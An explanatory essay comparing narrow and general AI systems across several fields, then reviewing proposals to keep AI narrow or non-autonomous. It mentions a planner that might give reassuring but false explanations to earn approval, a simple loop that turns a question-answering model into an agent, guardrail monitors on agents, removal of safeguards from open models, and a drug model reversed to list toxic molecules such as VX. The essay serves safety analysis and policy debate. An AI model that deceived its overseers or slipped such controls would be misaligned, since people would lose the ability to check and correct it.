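*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023), published in March 2023, described a language model that the financial data company Bloomberg built for finance. The model had 50 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Bloomberg assembled a training set of 363 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from company filings, news and other financial text, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat earlier general models of similar size on financial tasks by a wide margin.

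OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. That summer Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, gave it financial tests with only an instruction and at most 20 examples. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and also included small models that other researchers had trained for each task. All scores are out of 100:

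| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| The same for a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks used to compare them, although it was not built for finance. Li and colleagues think its larger size may be the reason. The small models did better than BloombergGPT on every task and clearly beat GPT-4 on two. But the small model that found names had been trained on very similar agreements. The same kind of model trained on general text scored 17 instead of 83, below the 36 that GPT-4 scored without any examples.

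BloombergGPT covered too many tasks to be tuned to any one of them, and it lacked GPT-4's general ability.

### Programming and mathematics olympiads

OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company gave its general-purpose model o1 extra training on programming and then added a contest strategy that people had designed:

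1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run every program on them, and group the programs whose outputs all match.
3. Rank the groups by a learned score and by how often their programs fail tests. Engineers had tuned this ranking on earlier olympiads.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask and moving to another group after failures.

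The system scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added 57 points. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general-purpose model, without the strategy. o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

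Part of o3's method resembled what the engineers had built by hand, though nobody had programmed o3 to use it. When it couldn't easily check a fast program, it often wrote a second one that slowly tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' answers on small inputs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 was also a later model with more training. OpenAI also didn't report what o3 would have scored with the old strategy. Hand-built strategies can still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used grouping and ranking to take a model that anyone can download to a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) added specialised training and repeated rounds of correction.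 These methods seem to make up for missing general ability, so they become less useful as models improve.

Mathematics followed a similar course. Google DeepMind entered two systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad: AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computation took two to three days, according to TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*.

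A year later a version of the general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit (Google DeepMind, 2025). It still had some special preparation, which according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* included a collection of worked solutions and hints on approaching olympiad problems. The older system, AlphaProof, kept the advantage that a computer could verify its proofs, whereas people had to read and grade Gemini's.

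AI has since moved on to research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By one count in early December, 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved within six months.

### Chess and proteins

In 2025 specialised chess engines were still far stronger than general-purpose models. The engine Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and, since 2020, has judged them with a small neural network trained only for chess. Players measure strength with Elo ratings. Against an opponent rated higher by some gap, a player's expected score per game is

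1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 400 points gives 9%, and a gap of 800 gives 1%.

In August 2025 Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. One of them lost every game because it kept proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated its rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual player. The best chess engines are rated above 3,500. The ratings come from different scales, and general-purpose models have improved since, but a gap of more than 2,000 points is very large.

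AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, which no general-purpose model could do at the time. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures. One of its main clues comes from comparing related proteins in different species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

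Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that AlphaFold's intuitive understanding of proteins "far exceeds that of any human". Restricting a system to a narrow range of tasks therefore doesn't limit how good it can be at them, and people may be unable to check its answers by their own judgement. AlphaFold helps people assess its predictions by giving a confidence score for each part of a structure.

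General-purpose models have begun to work on proteins too. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested whether they could identify functional regions and damaged sites, among other features, from the amino acid sequence alone. The models did much better than chance, but their wrong answers were worded as confidently as their correct ones. The paper did not compare them with specialised tools, so it does not show how far behind they are.

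### The 2026 hurricane season

Forecasters used to need separate models for a hurricane's path and its strength, because large air currents steer the storm while its strength depends on fine detail near the core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) presents one model that predicts both, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms.

The model starts with the present state of the atmosphere, predicts its state a little later, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. A forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's chips, so forecasters can generate 1,000 different versions. If 300 of them included hurricane-force winds in a town, the town's estimated risk would be 30%. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts.

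The model also did well in live use. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that up to 6 September the model's errors in predicting storms' paths five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the official ones, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle.

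A specialised weather model can predict some things well and others poorly. Lowry notes that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but was worse at predicting storm strength than a simple forecast based on past averages. Developers had to add a separate correction.

These are victories over physics-based models and human forecasters. They show that a narrow system can do outstanding work, but because the comparison included no language models, they don't show how a general-purpose model would have done. Google DeepMind's model is also less narrow than the methods it beat. One of the company's researchers told AFP, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), that it has no hurricane-specific model and uses the one it built for everyday weather.

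AI models can predict a hurricane's path, but people still issue the official forecasts. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predictions jumped about from one run to the next, while the official forecast shifted steadily east. Lowry explains that the Center deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, because evacuations are costly and officials can't reverse them every six hours. Its specialists also use aircraft and satellite observations to judge a storm's current structure.

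A system can be among the best in the world at its task and have almost no autonomy. AlphaFold and the weather model return a prediction, and a person decides what to do with it. If a power company connected the weather model to a program that switched off lines whenever the predicted wind passed a limit, the forecasts would be no better, but the combined system would act without anyone's approval. Much of the safety of such models comes from keeping prediction separate from action.

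### Rival tests in medicine and biology

Two medical studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Nature Medicine published an updated version in June 2026. On medical licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while neither specialised tool scored above 63%.

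Peer reviewers objected that the general-purpose models may have learned the answers to these public tests during training. The researchers therefore added 100 real questions from doctors and had 12 physicians judge the answers. The general-purpose models won again. Spichak (2026) recounts in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called for a retraction.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The main measure was

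win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

In a survey of physicians, OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. But OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed it.

The studies probably disagree partly because they used different questions. Feng, Patel and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users, while the real questions in the other study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of tool that doctors had originally asked did better. On questions from a public test, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1%. One physician told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on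 a difficult case. OpenEvidence is itself a language model trained on medical literature, so neither study tested a system as narrow as AlphaFold.

Narrower tools do better where the answer must come from a fixed list. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general-purpose models were less accurate than task-specific ones at matching medical terms to standard catalogues, and often invented entries. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters outperformed one with 7 billion at sorting patients' requests. Only the smaller model had been trained on the hospital's own data, so the comparison is uneven, but such training is a real advantage of specialising. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the specialised MedGemma outperformed much larger general-purpose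 models on medical images while needing far less computing power.

Biology has produced several results in the other direction:

- *AssayBench* (2026) asked models to predict which genes would matter in laboratory experiments. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 beat models built for biology. Their scores dropped more on the newest experiments, so they had probably gained something from reading about the older ones.
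- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested scientific reasoning from images and experimental details. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, against 25.0% for four science-specialised ones.
- *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compared a very large general science model with a specialised biology model trained on the same biological data. On predicting how brightly proteins glow, the larger model scored 78.14 and the specialised one 2.57.

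The last result is less decisive than it looks, because the winning model was far larger as well as more general. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* similarly notes that the medical models being compared differ in age, size and training, so a specialised model's worse performance doesn't prove that specialising was useless.

### What favours each kind

Specialised models do best with plenty of data of one kind, a fixed form of input and output, and a clear score. A chess program can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for. Its input is always a board position, its output is always a move, and every game has a definite result. Weather records go back decades, and each forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. AlphaFold had less data, but biologists had spent half a century collecting it in a standard format. In such cases,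 more training on the task would supply anything that knowledge of history or law could add.

General-purpose models have an advantage when a task requires knowledge that isn't in the task's data. Answering questions about company accounts takes arithmetic and reading comprehension as well as financial knowledge, and GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT was among its largest on these questions. Similarly, a patient with two unusual conditions may not resemble any case in a specialised medical dataset. A clear measure of success helps developers train general-purpose models as well as specialised ones, as the lengthening time horizons on software tasks show.

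*AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that larger protein models don't consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Language models tend to improve with more data and computing power, and developers hope the same will hold in biology. *AI for Biologists* argues, however, that biology has no single shared vocabulary or grammar, and that new kinds of data and models designed for them may help more than making models larger.

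The evidence so far supports the first premise of narrow-by-design safety more strongly for science and engineering than for advice. Narrow systems make some of the most valuable predictions in biology and weather. But a developer who builds a specialised language model for a whole profession has to keep rebuilding it, because general-purpose models get better at the profession's work even when nobody is trying to improve them at it.

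### General-purpose models that build narrow tools

Specialised and general-purpose models can also work together. A general-purpose model that can run software doesn't need to play chess well, because it can use the chess engine Stockfish. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for hospitals, in which a general-purpose model would coordinate specialised medical models and compare their findings. A clinician would make the final decision and handle cases that are too uncertain for the models.

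General-purpose models also help to make narrow systems. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million mathematics problems into formal language, which gave AlphaProof something to practise on. In May 2025 the company described AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models write programs directly:

1. Engineers supply a first version of the program and an automatic test that scores it.
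2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. The test scores each new version, and the best ones go into a pool.
4. Gemini draws on that pool for its next proposals, and the cycle repeats.

One result was a short formula that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google said it had used the formula for over a year, freeing an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide. Engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it and predict what it would do.

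Whether such a combination counts as narrow depends on whether the general-purpose model is still running. The job-assigning formula is as narrow as a thermostat. Engineers can list everything it does, and it would work the same way if Google switched Gemini off. The hospital arrangement keeps a general-purpose model running, so its limits are set by which questions it is allowed to accept and which programs it is allowed to reach. When o3 writes a program to check its own answer, a general-purpose system is using a narrow program.

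AlphaEvolve is also general, because engineers can apply it to a different problem by supplying a different test. A company could therefore deploy only narrow programs, inspect each one, and get many of the safety benefits of narrowness where the programs are used, but it would still own or rent the general-purpose model that wrote them.

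## Proposals to keep AI narrow, 2012 to 2026

Some proposals for making AI safe by restricting it limit the range of tasks a system can do, while others allow any range of tasks but limit the system's freedom to act on its conclusions. Similarly, a company that deploys only narrow programs but keeps a general-purpose model to write them has restricted only part of its AI.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

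In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donating to the institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to act on its own to maximise some score, and wanted to find a score that would make this safe. Karnofsky objected that software doesn't usually work like this. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

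He described a "tool" and an "agent" as programs with the same first step:

1. Using the data available, work out which action would score highest.
2. A tool then displays that action, its likely results and some alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build a tool without building an agent. Karnofsky therefore proposed restricting a program's autonomy but not its generality. He expected this to be safer because people could inspect the program's reasoning before anything happened, and because a program that only displays results would have no reason to deceive them. If the program needed more data, it would recommend collecting some, and people could stop reviewing kinds of request that had worked well for a while. The rule is for programmers to follow. Karnofsky thought that anyone reckless enough to launch an agent to gain power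 would also ignore safety theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. When a chess computer recommends a move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. A general planner would have to select what to explain, and its programmers would need a way to score the explanations. If they scored how pleased people were with the plan, the program might score well with reassuring but false explanations. Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without asking, such as a car's stability control, which applies the brakes itself, and trading programs, which place orders within microseconds. The writer Gwern Branwen later developed a related argument about competition.

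The history of automation supports Yudkowsky on the second point. Karnofsky's examples of tools were Google Maps, Google Search, Siri, the quiz program Watson and the chess program Rybka, which mostly give answers to a person. But PID loops have moved valves without human approval for decades, and autopilots were moving control surfaces before there were digital computers. Google's cooling system at first only made recommendations, but operators found them too much effort to carry out, and it now acts on its own. It makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is still a tool, and people issue the official forecasts. Systems seem to remain tools where decisions are few and mistakes could do serious harm.

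This record can't settle Yudkowsky's first point, because a route planner doesn't predict what its user will believe.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needed a single general AI. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document. The services would include developing new ones. If a client wanted something that no existing service could do, some services would interpret the request and ask for clarification, others would build and test a program, and others would monitor it in use. Together, the services could then do anything a general agent could.

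Drexler expected this to be safer because a service that finishes its task and stops has no long-term plans, so it gains nothing by acquiring power or avoiding shutdown. The service in use is also separate from the one that developed it, so it stays the same while people test it. He would let services have broad knowledge, arguing that a translation service benefits from knowing chemistry and history, and that training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on translating. His plan did not depend on a law, because he thought developers would have little reason to build a risky general agent if services could provide everything it offered.

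One of his examples was the self-driving car. The maker pools the experience of the whole fleet, improves the software centrally and sends the new version to every car, so the cars don't learn individually. If an event happens once in a million miles and each car drives 100 miles a day, one car would encounter it about once in 27 years, while a fleet of 1,000 would encounter it every 10 days. Waymo updates its fleet this way, so the example has held up well. But the cars also share mistakes, as when seven of them drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day.

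Translation, another of Drexler's examples, was usually a purpose-built service in 2019. A year later GPT-3 could translate, although nobody had designed it as a translator. Its developers had obtained a wide range of abilities by training one model instead of assembling many. Drexler's arrangement survives in systems like AlphaEvolve, where a general-purpose model develops a fixed program that engineers can read. His forecast about incentives looks weaker now that companies sell general agents. It isn't entirely wrong, because he allowed for agents with bounded tasks, and a coding agent that completes one assignment and stops might qualify.

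### Tegmark's alternative to a race

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should move quickly to gain a lead in powerful AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody could win such a race, because developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

Tegmark defines tool AI as any AI that helps people with particular goals and stays under their control, whatever its range. Under his proposal, each country would set safety standards for AI, strict for dangerous tools and light for harmless ones, and allow everything that met them. AGI would fail until its developers could show, with numbers, that they could control it. Companies would answer to national regulators, and for the riskiest systems the rules would cover development as well as sale. Tegmark expects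 countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did with drugs and aircraft, and then to harmonise them. The US and China could together press other countries to follow.

One of his examples of a numerical standard is that jet engines must fail less often than about once in a million hours. Automatic landing suits this kind of standard well, because engineers could add up the failure rates of its parts to argue that they had met the regulators' target.

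Tegmark's demand for numbers in advance makes more sense for AGI than for driverless cars, which he also counts as tool AI and wants to encourage. Nobody could calculate the cars' fatal crash rate from their design, and Waymo opened its service to the public more than two years before it reported its first million miles with no one at the wheel. If regulators had insisted on the numbers first, the cars would have stayed off the road, and there would be no evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do. That evidence came from letting the cars start in a small area and then widening it. Gradual expansion is reasonable for cars because one crash hurts only a few people, but it would be a poor way to find out whether anyone can control an AGI.

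He also describes today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of it. But even crews that want to keep control may have little time to exercise it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

### Aguirre's limits on computing and liability

The overlapping circles of autonomy, generality and intelligence are also the basis for a law proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The law would combine limits on computing with rules about who pays for harm.

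No model's output could draw on more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, including training, and no model could run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, the second limit is about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. The limits are very loose for narrow systems. He puts AlphaFold's computation at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside estimates suggest, AlphaFold took 2 × 10²⁰, and the cap is

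10²⁷ / (2 × 10²⁰) = 5 million

times as high. But it is also 50 times what GPT-4 used, so it would allow very general models. Aguirre intends it as a backstop against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and accepts that it is too blunt to keep out AGI.

The liability rules make finer distinctions between systems. Companies would have to pay for any harm caused by a system that combined high autonomy, generality and capability, even if they had not been careless, and their executives could be personally liable. Companies could avoid this by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong enough guarantees of control. Driverless cars would stay under existing regulation, and a capable general model that only answered questions would face ordinary liability. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it safe.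 Licensing would come later, because detailed regulation takes years to write.

He compares this to the law on explosives and other hazardous cargo. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but Knight Capital stood to bear any losses from its own trading program, and still nobody checked the technician's work.

Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that doing it reliably enough requires extensive knowledge of the world. Waymo's later use of a component adapted from Gemini is consistent with this, though the company started its service without one. Using such a component also complicates the exemption for narrow systems, because the car performs a narrow task but relies partly on a model derived from a general one.

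### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors propose "Scientist AI", a system that would be general but not an agent, which is a different strategy from keeping AI narrow. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most such disasters. Narrow systems limit intelligence, so even a narrow agent, such as one for driving or drug discovery, might be safe if it is weak enough outside its field. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate how probable things are.

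It would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight in proportion to

2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

so short theories that fit the data count most. The answer is an average over all the theories.

For example, suppose a laboratory robot proposes to mix two chemicals, and two theories fit past experiments equally well. The first takes 10 bits to state and predicts no danger. The second takes 12 bits and predicts an explosion half the time. The extra two bits make the second theory a quarter as likely as the first, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated risk is

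0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

A system that relied only on the best theory would approve the mixture, but one that averaged the theories and had a risk limit of 1% would block it. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail on other companies' agents, and also to help researchers.

Bengio and colleagues compare their method to computer Go, where a program can generate as many practice games as it needs from rules that fit on a page. The analogy is good for problems whose rules people already know, such as many in physics, but weaker elsewhere. They acknowledge that such methods have done less well when a system had to learn the rules first. Refineries had similar trouble when they first tried the mathematics of missile guidance.

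By early 2025, researchers had tried the method only on short theories in specialised fields. The short-term plan was to adapt an existing advanced model into a guardrail. Such a guardrail might share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if both came from the same model, whereas the three channels of the Trident's autopilot had no parts in common.

### The system-safety argument

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology approaches AI safety through system safety engineering, which studies accidents in whole systems, including their operators and rules. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson to distinguish safety from reliability. A face-recognition program can be very reliable and still do harm if a government uses it for persecution. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but the errors rarely matter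 because pilots get fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

If safety depends on the surroundings, nobody can call a model safe without saying what it is for. A general-purpose model has no defined use, so Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. He also cites what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. He concludes that organisations should often choose simpler models for safety-critical work. The duty falls on those who build and use the systems, with regulators enforcing it.

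The accident record supports much of this. The flash crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. Knight's router, with its abandoned code, relocated counter and reused setting, is a good example of the curse of flexibility. But the router was narrow, so narrowness does not protect against bad maintenance. The 737 MAX's MCAS software was even simpler, and Boeing's safety analysis of it was wrong.

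Simpler models can also be less accurate. General-purpose models beat specialised tools in one of the two recent medical comparisons, so a hospital that avoided general-purpose models might get worse answers. A reasonable response, suggested by Dobbe's argument, is that test scores don't show how a model will affect patients once doctors use it on a busy ward.

### Which proposals require narrowness

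| Proposal | Can the system be general? | Can it act alone? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Yes | No | Programmers |
| Drexler | As a collection, with bounded tasks for each service | Within its task | Developers, by choice |
| Tegmark | If its developers can control it | On the same condition | Companies, under national standards |
| Aguirre | Yes, unless it is also highly autonomous and capable | Yes, unless it is also highly general and capable | AI developers and chip companies |
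| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | No | Developers, backed by laws and treaties |
| Dobbe | Often not, in safety-critical settings | Depends on the setting | Organisations that build or use it there |

Drexler and Dobbe come closest to asking for narrow systems. The other proposals would mostly restrict autonomy, or the combination of autonomy with generality and high capability.

### Joining bounded parts into an agent

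Anyone with access to a system that only answers questions can turn it into an agent with a short loop:

1. Ask which step would best advance a goal.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Report the result to the system and ask again.

Bengio and colleagues warn that users could do this to Scientist AI, on purpose or by accident. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He accepts that services could build dangerous agents on request, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The flash crash showed on a small scale how programs with separate owners can produce a result that none of the owners wanted.

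The best reply is that somebody has to make each connection and can limit it. Drexler would restrict the information and resources that pass between services. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that was too likely to lead to harm. The flash crash supports this idea, because all the E-mini trades passed through one exchange, and a five-second pause there was enough to steady the price.

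But such limits work only while whoever controls the connections wants to keep them. They do little to stop someone who has a copy of the model and is trying to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures alone can't solve this, and call for laws and treaties too.

### Dangerous narrow models

A model doesn't have to be general or autonomous to help someone do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model good at biology, and that large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either.

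In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described an experiment with their model for inventing drugs, which normally gave molecules lower scores if they were likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed this so that likely toxicity raised the score, and in under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules, and doing so would have been much harder than generating the list.

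Aguirre makes exceptions for this. He would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and only answered questions. In Keep The Future Human he also calls for strong restrictions on which powerful models companies may release to the public, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they can modify. This is a good answer, but it complicates the rules, since regulators would have to examine what each model is good at as well as how general it is.

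The objection is also no reason to prefer general models. A general model that was equally good at virology could also help with other parts of the plan, such as buying equipment without attracting attention. Developers can try to remove the dangerous knowledge from either kind of model.

### Agreement among rivals

Tegmark argues that countries can start restricting AGI without a treaty, even though a country that gave it up might fear that a rival would build it first. He says they would restrict it to protect their own people, the same reason they test drugs.

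This works only if governments agree that AGI endangers whoever builds it. Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control at q, and considers that outcome ten times as bad as success would be good. If G is the value of success and holding back is worth nothing, racing looks better when

(1 − q) × G > q × 10G

which is true if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that estimated the risk at 20% would hold back, while one that estimated it at 5% would race. Fear of coming second makes racing attractive at higher risks too, because holding back then has a cost of its own.

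Aguirre thinks the US and China, at least, would each have to decide against superintelligence and then agree on a way to check compliance. He argues that checking is feasible because one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. The chips could be designed to report their location, block connections to large clusters, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a licence.

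Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits. Aguirre cites research on image recognition, where the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a model within the cap could do what would once have taken

2.5⁵ ≈ 98

times as much computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would catch more companies.

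Aguirre mentions, as a precedent for restraint, that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. The comparison is weak because there is little sign that generals wanted such soldiers. They have wanted autonomous machines, and they missed Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned combat vehicles mainly because the technology was not ready.

Dobbe's advice requires much less agreement, because a hospital can choose a simpler model whatever other hospitals do. But its choice would not stop anyone from building AGI.

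### Benefits given up

Some benefits may come only, or much sooner, from systems that are both general and autonomous. Tegmark thinks waiting another couple of decades for safe AGI would be worth it. Aguirre argues that the choice is lopsided, because people can still build AGI later if it proves safe but may be unable to undo a disaster. He says "almost everyone" would still get the rewards. The exceptions include people who would die in the meantime of diseases that AGI might have cured, and there could be a great many of them over twenty years.

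The other losses depend on the proposal. A world with only narrow systems would lose most of what AI has recently done for office work and programming. But most of these proposals allow general models that answer questions or work under supervision, so the main loss would be general systems that work unattended for long periods.

The loss from a ban has grown since Aguirre and Tegmark wrote. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the best models' time horizon on software tasks rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. A ban would now take away products that people use, whereas earlier it would mainly have prevented future ones. The same progress also makes the danger more immediate, so it doesn't settle whether a ban is worth that loss.

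### Campaigns and a proposed ban

Campaigners have mostly asked for a ban on superintelligence, without asking for other AI to be narrow. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Hardin's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists Bengio among the first signatories, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. In a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, another signatory put the number of prominent supporters at over 800 and argued for preventing superintelligence outright.

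In its *Campaign Statement*, the campaign group ControlAI describes many AI systems as "benign" and asks for an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence. Liberal and Conservative parliamentarians in Canada support the campaign, and ControlAI quotes an endorsement from Stuart Russell, the textbook writer.

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His ban is stricter than the one the Future of Life Institute called for, which would end once the technology was safe. Neither ban would require a company to replace an existing general-purpose model with a narrow one, though a pause could stop the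 company from building a better general model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, and he meant the same thing by AGI as Aguirre does, OpenAI was already selling the kind of system that Aguirre's rules are meant to prevent.

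## Making a model narrow on purpose, 2023 to 2026

Sperry's autopilot could only keep a plane level. Like other older narrow systems, it lacked other abilities because no engineer had built them in. General-purpose models pick up abilities that nobody planned, so a developer who wants a narrow model has to remove abilities or keep them from forming.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a company building a model for one field now typically adapts a general-purpose model instead of training a new one. A coding assistant made this way may retain knowledge of Roman history and cake recipes, which wastes some computing power but does no harm. It may also retain knowledge that could do harm, such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

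Developers can make a model narrow by leaving a subject out of the training data, training a finished model to lose an ability, using a large model to train a small one, or restricting what an unchanged model may do.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns little about a subject that its training text never covers. Checking trillions of words carefully would cost too much, so developers often filter the text in two steps. A fast search picks out documents that contain suspicious terms, and a small trained model then classifies each of those documents as keep or drop.

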